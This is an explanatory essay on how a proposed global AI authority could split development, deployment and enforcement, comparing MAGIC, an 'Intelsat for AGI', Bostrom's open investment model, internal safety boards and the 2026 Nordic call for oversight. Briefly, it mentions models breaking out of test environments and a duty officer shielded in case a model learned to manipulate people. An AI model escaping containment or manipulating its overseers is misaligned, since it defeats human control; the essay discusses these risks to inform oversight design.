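# Dividing development, deployment and enforcement to keep a global AI authority limited

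## What would be divided, and what is the division meant to prevent?

A global AI authority is a proposed international organisation in which governments would pool the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, in one project that they sponsor and oversee together. In the stronger versions, they would also forbid anyone else to build such systems. No such authority exists, and some of the proposals run to only a few pages. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) knew of no frontier AI effort under any international body or, as far as the public record shows, under any national government. A small number of private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the international response as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding.

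The idea of a global AI authority has some support in industry and politics. In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, had told staff about three ways the race to build AI might end. Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar* (2026) gives the details. In the first, an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, would audit powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power. In the second, the leading laboratories would merge into a single organisation like the physics centre CERN. In the third, one developer would get so far ahead that it could cut its rivals off from chips. Altman called the third terrible and reportedly favoured the first. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports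 that more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, though so far it is only a call.

An organisation strong enough to stop everyone else from building frontier AI would itself be worth fearing. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) lists as one drawback of a global project that, if successful, it "could become a powerful entity in comparison to a single signatory state." One response is to divide the authority so that no group inside or near it holds everything needed to rule through it. Which functions can be divided depends on how people make and run AI systems.

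### Weights, training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, points out that developers cannot recall weights after releasing them to the public. Stolen weights would presumably be no easier to get back, which is why most designs for an authority put so much emphasis on who holds them.

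Training sets the model's weights. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the main stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

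Inference means running a finished model to get answers from it. Most users do this through an application programming interface (API), which carries a request to the model and returns the answer. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a reference guide for the US Congress, contrasts closed models, which are used this way, with open models, whose weights the developer publishes. Users of a closed model never have access to its weights, so a project could let a member state use a model extensively without giving the state possession of it.

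Training and inference both need computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of chips in data centres. Compute is the part of AI that a government can most easily see and count. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who believe a global pause on frontier training is feasible concede that training a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect. But they argue that training a model well beyond today's frontier would be easier to detect, because it would tie up hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The supply of chips is also concentrated, since a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

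### Building, releasing and policing

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that nine states train a model together. He calls the project an "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. He uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing secrets, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of chips.

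Development is the work of gathering data, running the data centres, and training and testing the model. The nine could do it with their own staff or hire a company.

Deployment means deciding who may use the model and for what, including whether a hospital, a government ministry or an army may have it. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes two ways for a jointly trained model to reach its users. They can connect to the project's own copy through an API, or the project can give the weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating state, which then serves its own users. The second option gives the project less control, because it has to ask the licensed bodies to return the weights, whereas it can cut off an API user immediately.

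Enforcement is detecting and stopping forbidden AI work elsewhere. In MacAskill's draft treaty, members may not train a model with more than 10^27 elementary calculations without the project's approval, and they accept oversight to check that the model cannot do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that train such models without permission lose their AI-related trade with its members. Checking and punishing could be separated too. Much of the checking would depend on tools such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the international proposals rely on such tools and that none yet exists in a form good enough for a treaty.

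Development and deployment are harder to separate in practice than on paper, because developers also use their own models in-house. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders know especially little about this internal use. The engineers who train the nine states' model could use it for weeks before any deployment board met to discuss who may have it.

### How a developer could become a government

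Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, sets out the argument that motivates a division. It assumes that developers can make an AGI reliably follow the aims they give it. Someone then has to write those aims into a document, which developers call a model specification or constitution, and someone has to settle the cases it leaves unclear. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would also decide on amendments. So by default the board would control how its AI systems and their successors behave.

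AGI might set off an intelligence explosion, speeding up AI research so much that the project soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The project could then hold what MacAskill and Hadshar call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination unless others act quickly. They imagine it automating more than 99% of the economy, raising its own army, disarming other powers without bloodshed and preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. It would in effect be a world government that nobody had voted for, and it alone would decide whether to give power back.

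The argument depends almost entirely on that "if". MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be. They include "not much" happening among the possible outcomes and describe their note as work in progress. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, likewise treats the possibility that human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) goes further, arguing that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available means of correction would fail.

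That demand is fair, and the Forethought note partly meets it by identifying who could correct each kind of developer. A company's government has an army and can monitor the company or take it over. Other governments can restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips. A coalition that contains the whole chip supply chain has more force of its own and fewer potential adversaries. This is awkward for the nine-state project, because its broad membership makes it more legitimate than a national project but also removes many of the outsiders who could restrain it. Most of the restraint therefore has to come from inside.

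MacAskill wants "at least a short-term" monopoly, mainly because a developer with no close rival can slow down during an intelligence explosion. He puts a high value on being able to pause at times, even if only for a few months. Such a developer can also bring forward the less dangerous uses of AI, ban some of the worst, and guard the weights more easily. He would accept AGI arriving sooner if its developers gained more control over the pace. He would prefer a coalition to hold the monopoly, because he thinks no single country should end up controlling superintelligence. He is not confident about any of this. When he compares the project with well-regulated private companies, his main hesitations are worse decision-making, bureaucracy and concentrated power.

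Others reject the monopoly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power and that no one company should emerge as the sole winner. This view suits a company in the race, but it is not unreasonable. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) would delay superintelligence until 2040 without a monopoly, by combining public AI research, dozens of companies at the frontier and a standoff in which the parties could destroy one another's computing hardware. If such a plan can achieve the same delay, there need be no monopoly to divide. Those who doubt that it can, and who also take the world-government argument seriously, end up wanting a monopoly divided so that no one can use it alone.

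### Four kinds of division against three dangers

Dividing the nine-state project could mean several things. Division by function gives development, deployment and enforcement to different bodies. Division by component splits up something that works only when whole. For example, each of the nine states might keep one part of the encrypted weights. Division by consent leaves the thing whole but requires enough parties to agree, by vote or by cryptographic key, before anyone may use it. Division by territory spreads the data centres over several countries. A single mechanism can combine these kinds of division. MacAskill, for example, would hand out parts of the weights and also require two-thirds of the founders, six of the nine, to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

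What the division is meant to prevent also varies, and designs that work against one danger can be useless against another.

The first danger is that the members themselves grant the authority ever more powers, without anyone breaking a rule. For example, the enforcement body might uncover a secret training run and ask for the right to enter every large data centre. After the next scare it might ask to see what runs inside them, and each time the nine members agree because the request is reasonable. Splitting the weights doesn't prevent this, since the states that hold the parts are the same states that keep agreeing. Nor does spreading the data centres, and voting rules help only while enough members want to refuse. Division by function is the most likely to help, because inspectors with no model of their own have less power to combine with each new grant, although legal and political theorists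 disagree about how long such separations hold. MacAskill's safeguard against this danger is to make his treaty an interim arrangement, which the members must replace within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

Preventing the host state from seizing the project requires dividing control of the data centres and the model weights, because separate boards for building and releasing the model would offer little protection against force. MacAskill's plan puts half the project's compute in the United States. It splits the weights and gives all nine leaderships access to kill switches, explicitly in case the US takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Bostrom, who worries about governments expropriating an AGI company, suggests placing data centres in several jurisdictions, where other governments could seize them in response if the US broke its word. Spreading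 out the data centres is weak protection on its own, though, and needs to be combined with split weights. Training usually takes the most compute, so a host that captured a complete set of weights and half the chips might well be able to run the finished model without the other half.

The division is also meant to guard against the project's own staff and leaders. A director and a few engineers might secretly use the model for themselves, or alter its specification so that it and its successors obey them. Bostrom notes that the Manhattan Project had little oversight, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed and Harry Truman, as vice-president, did not. He adds that AGI could be well suited to coups because it could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work. Placing data centres in nine countries does not stop people who administer all of them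 centrally. Separate bodies for development and deployment help more, provided the deployment body can see what the developers do in-house. Splitting the weights protects a stored model, but it gives less protection to a model still in training unless the training itself requires several parties' agreement.

Requiring consent is also supposed to protect against captured leaders. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) supposes that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian intentions at any one time. If *n* such leaders would all have to conspire, the chance that they all have such intentions is 0.2 to the power *n*, which for four leaders is 0.16%. The paper calls this calculation very simplified, and it makes the design look safer than it is. If any six of nine leaders would be enough, there are 84 possible sets of six, and the chance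 that at least six have such intentions is about 0.3% on the same assumptions, nearly fifty times what the formula gives for *n* = 6.

That is still small, but the formula also treats the leaders as independent of one another, which is a larger problem. A commenter on the forum version, Ebenezer Dukakis, objected that political disagreement runs mostly within countries, so like-minded factions could win in many democracies together, and urged designers to guard above all against correlated failures. Even a 1% chance of such factions winning all nine governments together would outweigh everything the multiplication gained beyond the third leader. The odds also don't improve for decisions that need only one party's consent. In MacAskill's plan, the United States has 52% of the votes and a simple majority settles most questions, so the protection covers only the decisions that the treaty lists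 as major.

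## Who would build the system, and who would decide on its use?

Anyone designing a global AI authority has to decide who trains its models, who approves their release, who runs the servers through which people use them, and who can change these arrangements later. Most designs are specific about training but vague about later changes. This is a serious gap because institutions usually expand their powers by changing their own rules.

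### Everything in one facility

The simplest answer is to have one institution both build the system and decide on its use. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single facility with the sole right to train AI above a set amount of computing power. Signatory states would ban all other training on that scale. They would order cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of the jobs they run, to refuse jobs above the limit, and they would restrict exports of AI chips to countries that did not join. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) recommend MAGIC together with a global cap on training compute and a duty on developers to show that risks are acceptably low.

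MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest at the time, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within known limits. They would build stronger models only after proving the weaker ones safe. If they couldn't prove that, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The facility would have no connection to the internet. Each staff member would know only part of the work, and anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison. The first products would be narrow scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose systems would come later, if the researchers could make them safe enough for member states to deploy.

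Hausenloy and colleagues want the facility's results to pass a safety check before release, but they name no separate body to do the checking, so MAGIC would presumably check its own work. They also give no voting rules. These gaps matter for decisions about the compute threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so the proposal would have MAGIC lower the threshold over time. Each reduction might be well justified on safety grounds, but it would also extend the facility's monopoly to smaller systems, and the facility itself would be arguing for it.

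A serious argument for keeping development, deployment and enforcement together is that a model might become dangerous during training, before any outside auditor sees it. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want overseers who watch constantly and can abort a training run, which they think only a centralised facility makes possible. But this is mainly an argument for putting inspectors inside the laboratory, and those inspectors could still answer to someone other than its director. The proposal partly provides for this by mentioning a monitoring agency for safety techniques and an outside auditing body that could complement MAGIC, but it doesn't say what either could do if MAGIC ignored them.

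### Companies under contract, governments on the board

In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", MacAskill's nine-state plan, private companies would build the system. The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. The project would own the resulting models. Companies could buy shares in it and collect profits, but they would have no votes.

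A board of governors would hold the votes, with a representative from every country that had contributed more than 1% of the investment. The board would choose the contractor and set limits on the model specification, such as a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. It would also decide when to deploy a model, when to release the weights, and whether to let a company commercialise the technology.

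This arrangement separates the engineers from the people who decide on release, and the board could in principle replace a contractor that misbehaved. But replacing one in the middle of a training run would be hard, and the board would depend on the contractor for most of what it knew about the model. Hiring two or three developers would help, because the board could compare their accounts. The draft treaty allows several developers but doesn't require them. It also doesn't specify who would run the API. The contractor is the most likely candidate, because it would already employ the people who understand the system. In that case, the company that trained the model would also control everyday access to it.

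The plan does much less to separate deployment from enforcement. The board that decides on deployment also decides which outside countries to cut off from AI-related trade, and it has the final say on enforcing the project's agreements. A company does the engineering, but one body holds the main political powers, much as it would in MAGIC.

The draft treaty treats amendments as major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. MacAskill's main proposal also calls for the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text omits this condition. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and 23% would be for sale to buyers that include companies and individuals, who get no votes. If such buyers took all 23% and the treaty counted only voting shares, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds, and could amend the treaty alone. With the founders' condition restored,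 it would still need the consent of five of the other eight founding members.

The list of major decisions doesn't include starting or stopping a training run. The members would need two-thirds of the votes to adopt a responsible scaling policy, which sets the safeguards developers must have in place before building more capable models. Decisions the policy left open would presumably need only a simple majority, which the US would have by itself.

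### What became of Intelsat's manager

MacAskill took much of this plan from the original Intelsat, which also weighted votes towards the largest investor, required supermajorities for important matters, and contracted out the technology. Like Intelsat, the plan starts with a quick interim agreement among a few allies and a promise to renegotiate. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes Intelsat's history.

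In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite network with other nations. Communications carriers owned half of it and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. Two years later the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that founded Intelsat. A committee of members governed Intelsat, while COMSAT managed the system for them and hired other companies, chosen by competition, to develop the technology. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

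The committee, the manager and the builders were separate, but that did little to limit American control. The manager was an American company, and the US held 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. On fourteen important matters, the US needed another 12.5%, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

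The interim agreements required the US to convene talks on permanent ones, and all parties expected the American technical lead to have shrunk by then. The talks began in 1969, and the new agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US vote at 40% and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. They also transferred management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, over a transition that lasted until 1979.

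Control of Intelsat became more widely shared after the organisation absorbed its manager, even though this reduced the formal separation of functions, because the manager had belonged to the country that already dominated the votes. Dividing functions between bodies limits power only when those bodies answer to different people. The contractors that MacAskill suggests for an AGI project are all American or American-owned, so a split between the board and its contractor would do little to restrain the US.

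It is also doubtful that US control of an AGI project would loosen over time, as it did with Intelsat. The other members gained influence in 1973 partly because their own technology was catching up. Forethought acknowledges that if American dominance in AI grows instead, the US may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. MacAskill's interim treaty could run until five years after AGI, and if there is an intelligence explosion, the leading country might by then have little reason to negotiate. The founding members would therefore be wise to assume that the interim rules will be permanent.

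Intelsat also failed to keep its monopoly. The interim agreements ruled out regional systems, but the permanent ones included a procedure for setting them up. Domestic satellites, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then took away much of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001. Armed forces had also built their own satellite systems. Intelsat's loss of its monopoly was not a disaster for satellite communications, but a similar loss would defeat the purpose of an AGI project meant to ensure that nobody else builds AGI. Such a project would need much stronger means of keeping rivals out than Intelsat had.

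### Separate bodies for separate jobs

Other designs start from the functions and ask which of them belong in the same organisation. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sort them into four possible bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build expert agreement about risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does for global warming
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance
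- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would widen access to the most advanced systems
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers the computing power and models they need to work on reducing risks

Ho and colleagues put functions together when one helps with another. By the same reasoning, some functions are better kept apart. A body that measures its success by how many countries use its models has a motive to be lenient when it inspects those countries. States would soon dispute the findings of a scientific panel that could also punish them. Safety research is harder to place, because researchers need access to the strongest models and must work closely with whoever builds them. Ho and colleagues present all four bodies as tentative and say important questions about their viability remain open. The commission, for example, would have to reach a consensus in a field with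 little research to draw on.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an international joint laboratory a monopoly on developing and running very high-risk AI. States would leave low-risk AI alone and license higher-risk AI under common standards. Nobody could develop systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. Alongside the laboratory, there could be a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, and a mechanism for settling disputes.

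Here the laboratory both builds and operates the riskiest permitted systems, while other bodies handle standards, politics and disputes. The dispute mechanism is an important addition that neither MAGIC nor Intelsat for AGI includes. If a state believed that the agency had exceeded its mandate, it could complain to a body other than the council that directs the agency. How much this would help depends on whether the laboratory and the council would obey a ruling against them.

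*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, separates the tasks in time. It starts with measures meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. States would then build international institutions strong enough to keep those measures in place despite their rivalries, and would develop transformative AI under human control only after that. If the order held, the overseers would be established before there was a powerful laboratory to oversee. In the forum discussion of the plan, one reader suggested that industry might accept it more readily if GUARD, its joint development project, could raise money by selling shares and API subscriptions. That might well be true, but member states would lose one of their simplest means of control, withholding funds, and GUARD would have a commercial reason to release its models sooner.

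Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long favoured international bodies of this kind. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted regulation to begin with something like the UN's climate panel and also hoped for an equivalent of CERN. According to a listener's notes on *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he still thought a "CERN for AI" was the best path for the last few years before AGI. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies agreed to one. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes his reply, "I think so", and his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached.

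Hassabis's latest plan, set out in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), is more modest. It calls for an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the US securities industry's federally supervised self-regulator. Companies would continue to train and operate their own models. At first they would voluntarily submit the most capable ones for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) notes that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers mounted.

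This is functional separation without a joint laboratory, and it may be the easiest version to set up. The body's independence is open to question, because industry would provide most of the money and the laboratories would at first help develop the tests, though Hassabis wants the body to write its own secret tests eventually. Since the review comes just before release, it would do little about how a company uses the model in-house in the preceding months. The body would also be American, although Hassabis hopes it would lead to shared international standards.

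States may never choose between these blueprints. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that several institutions with different functions will emerge, with no single organisation in charge. Functions would then be divided without anyone having planned it. That might make an authority that is too powerful less likely, but it could also leave some functions with no one responsible for them.

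### Dividing a project from the inside

A laboratory needs separate rules for using a model internally before release. Drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes some for an AGI project run by the US government in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Many of them would also suit an international project.

Its central body is a civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress. The developers would need the board's approval before and after the main stage of training, before any internal use of the model, and before giving the model access to additional systems, data or computing power. For each approval, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the developers' safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe in a particular setting.

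Two further units would monitor the developers. An audit team would check that staff followed the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the rules. A risk-monitoring team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint and would have no part in managing the risks it measured. This is more separation than some experts advise. In 1983 the US National Research Council, in a report mainly about hazardous chemicals, called for a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. It did not recommend separating the staff, because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them anyway, because a race with rival states would put heavy pressure on anyone estimating the risks, and suggests weekly meetings so that they keep sharing information.

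Stopping would be much easier than continuing. Any member of the technical staff could ask for a halt, and one duty officer would carry it out. That officer would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A pause longer than about an hour would need approval from more senior staff, with the board making the final decision. The president could also order a halt. The arrangement is based on Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it if they suspect a defect. A saboteur could pose as a worried employee, but the need for senior approval limits the damage.

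These rules could produce very long pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than existing ones, and concludes that the project will probably have to stop at some point. A board that kept to its standard would then block a government that feared losing the race, and Congress or the president might well find a way around the board.

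As far as possible, the board would have authority only over technical safety. The wider government would decide whether to use a model for forecasting or intelligence work against an adversary. This limit is meant to keep the board from becoming too powerful, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line is blurred, since worries about a rival could affect how much danger the board will tolerate. The limit also means that the board could not refuse a safe model to a president who planned to misuse it. Every unit in the scheme belongs to the same state, and the paper puts the concentration of power outside its scope. An international project could improve on this by having different member states appoint the board, the auditors and the risk monitors.

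### Several laboratories, or none that governments own

Development itself can also be divided. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly governed laboratories instead of a single one. Hausenloy and colleagues allow for something similar as a variant of MAGIC, with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each set their own scientific direction. They think a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research but warn that it would make security and control harder.

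A network of laboratories could help limit power. Researchers at one laboratory could test the claims of another, and a director who secretly took over one would not control the others. Both benefits depend on how much the laboratories share. If every site holds the latest weights, someone who captures only the least secure site still gets them. If a single board governs the whole network, it is as powerful as it would be if there were only one laboratory.

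Bostrom would leave development to companies. Under his Open Global Investment model, one or more corporations build AGI, people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, and the host government regulates them like other firms, but more closely. Each company decides what to develop, whom to sell it to and on what terms. The host, which he mostly assumes is the US, can forbid the release of an unsafe product or halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety standards. In return, it promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom sees this as a kind of dual veto, because neither the company nor the host government can do much without the other. Other governments can vote their shares and regulate what the company sells on their territory.

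Bostrom's main reason for avoiding an intergovernmental project is that company law already exists. Courts, investors and officials know how it works, while a treaty organisation would be new, slow to set up and perhaps too cumbersome to keep pace with the technology. He thinks private money could pay for development and existing AI companies would resist his model less. Investors in many countries, including members of the political and economic elite, would also have a personal interest in opposing a seizure. Intelsat for AGI proposes a project that would also have shareholders and would pay companies to do the work, but Bostrom suspects AI firms would rather run their own projects than work under contract on someone else's.

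But wide share ownership doesn't guarantee that power is widely held. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class, perhaps for founders and other key parties, carries a thousand. If special shares made up 1% of the total, their holders would have about 91% of the votes. He says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely spread too. Still, a few people in such a company could hold most of the power to change its charter.

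Bostrom also defends the model as fairer than an American state project, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, against 0.96 for a US project in which all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any. The nine founding members of Intelsat for AGI have a little under a tenth of the world's population, so the same calculation gives about 0.91 for the coalition if all their citizens had equal stakes. The plan favours the US, which would raise the figure, but it also reserves equity for other countries, which would lower it. By this measure, open investment is clearly fairer than an American monopoly but hardly fairer than a coalition.

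### One divided project or several rivals?

Bostrom takes no side on whether there should be one AGI company or many. He says competition would bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is a technology like others, but would be dangerous if AGI carries extraordinary risks. One danger is that, as MacAskill argues, a developer with close rivals would fall behind if it slowed down. Another is that a company that refused to sell a harmful product would leave the market to a less scrupulous one. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly argues that a single project could apply thresholds for pausing without worrying that a more reckless competitor would benefit.

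Supporters of having several rivals can reply that competitors restrain one another even when nobody follows the rules, whereas every safeguard in a divided project depends on people who might abandon it. This is a good argument while the rivals are closely matched. But an intelligence explosion could give one of them a lead that the others couldn't close, and they would then be unable to restrain it when the world most needed them to. A divided project would face the same shock with rules untested under such pressure, but its members would at least have agreed beforehand on what the leader may not do.

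Bostrom points out that a joint project wouldn't end the competition by itself. States would also have to shut down their own efforts and forbid private ones, and he sees little sign that they will. If they became willing to do so for an international project, he adds, they might be just as willing to do so for a single American company with shareholders around the world. He admits that the comparison may fail, since China, for example, might give up its own projects for an intergovernmental body but not for an American firm. This is a large exception because a monopoly would depend heavily on China.

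Forethought argues that the plan is feasible because the US would have reasons to join. Joining would secure its chip supply, attract foreign talent and let it share the cost of training, which MacAskill expects to reach $1 trillion for the largest run by the end of the decade. US allies could also apply pressure by withholding lithography machines, threatening to supply China instead or starting an "Airbus for AGI" of their own. MacAskill grants that many of these threats look unlikely at present, but argues that governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close. However, a plan that depends on leaders recognising an intelligence explosion in advance may come too late, while the companies in Bostrom's proposal already exist.

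*AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes one intermediate option, in which an international organisation controls computing resources while every participating nation keeps substantial means of its own to monitor and halt dangerous AI development. Members would still be able to act against the organisation.

Even competing companies might need to pause at some point, and each would have to trust the others to stop. An enforcement body would have to check that they had stopped and be able to act if they hadn't. That body could also expand its powers, so choosing several rivals doesn't remove the need to limit a central authority.

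The table compares the designs that are specific enough to set side by side.

| Design | Who trains | Who approves release | Who runs access | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | One international facility | MAGIC, after a safety check | Member states might deploy general-purpose systems | No amendment procedure; MAGIC would lower the compute threshold |
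| Intelsat for AGI, from Forethought | One or more companies under contract | Board of governors, by supermajority | Left open; probably the contractor | Two-thirds of votes, plus two-thirds of founding members in the main proposal |
| Framework convention, from Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A joint laboratory for very high-risk AI, licensed developers for higher-risk AI | Licensing under common standards, which an agency monitors | The joint laboratory, for very high-risk AI | A council takes the key political decisions |
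| US government project, from Hastings-Woodhouse | The project's technical teams | An expert board on safety, the wider government on strategic use | The project, for internal use | Congress, which gives the board its authority |
| Standards body, from Hassabis | Competing companies | The standards body, at first on a voluntary basis | The companies | The body updates its tests; the US would make them binding |
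| Open Global Investment, from Bostrom | One or more companies | The company, subject to the host government's veto | The company | Shareholders for the charter, legislatures for the law |

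## Who would enforce the rules, and with what powers?

Enforcing a rule on AI takes four steps. Someone has to set a standard precise enough that violations can be identified, such as a limit on training compute. Someone has to verify that states and developers comply. If the evidence suggests a violation, someone has to judge whether it is a breach, and then someone has to impose a penalty. Within a country, legislatures, police and courts do this work. When a state breaks an international rule, the penalty is usually left to other states, which may not impose one.

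To have a monopoly, a global AI authority would need to stop outsiders from training forbidden models. Its members would also need a way to stop the authority from breaking its own rules. Most proposals go into far more detail about enforcement against outsiders, but the same powers may be useless against the authority itself. For example, a board that can cut off a rival's supply of chips is unlikely to do the same to its own laboratory.

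### What governments have asked for so far

The closest thing to an official proposal came from Norway and Finland on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and 20 other leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

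This covers setting standards and, more loosely, verification, since an institution could enable checks without carrying them out. It leaves judgement to a meeting of states, with no rule for how they would decide, and includes no power to punish. Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and leaves governments to negotiate the thresholds.

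The first signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, but nobody from the United States, China, Britain or France. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. PYMNTS reported that 30 or more leaders backed an international AI agency, presumably the same group after further endorsements. Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, four of the nine founding members in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", signed at the launch. The Dutch could impose a serious penalty by withholding ASML's lithography machines.

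Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, told the broadcaster NRK that the Call had no real power, as Eriksen (2026) reported in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected to the whole approach. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a world treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He thought the EU and the US could stop reckless behaviour quickly by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, and by threatening executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. He is right that governments already have powers of punishment that an international AI body is unlikely to get soon. But a government can use them only against companies within its reach, and it may not want to use them against its own projects.

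On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter calling for a narrower international body, which would set containment standards for AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists eventually want to make public. Developers would at first keep frontier models air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) and submit to independent oversight. The scientists were prompted by a series of cases in which models broke out of their test environments. One of these, according to the Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), involved an OpenAI model and Hugging Face, a platform for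 sharing AI models.

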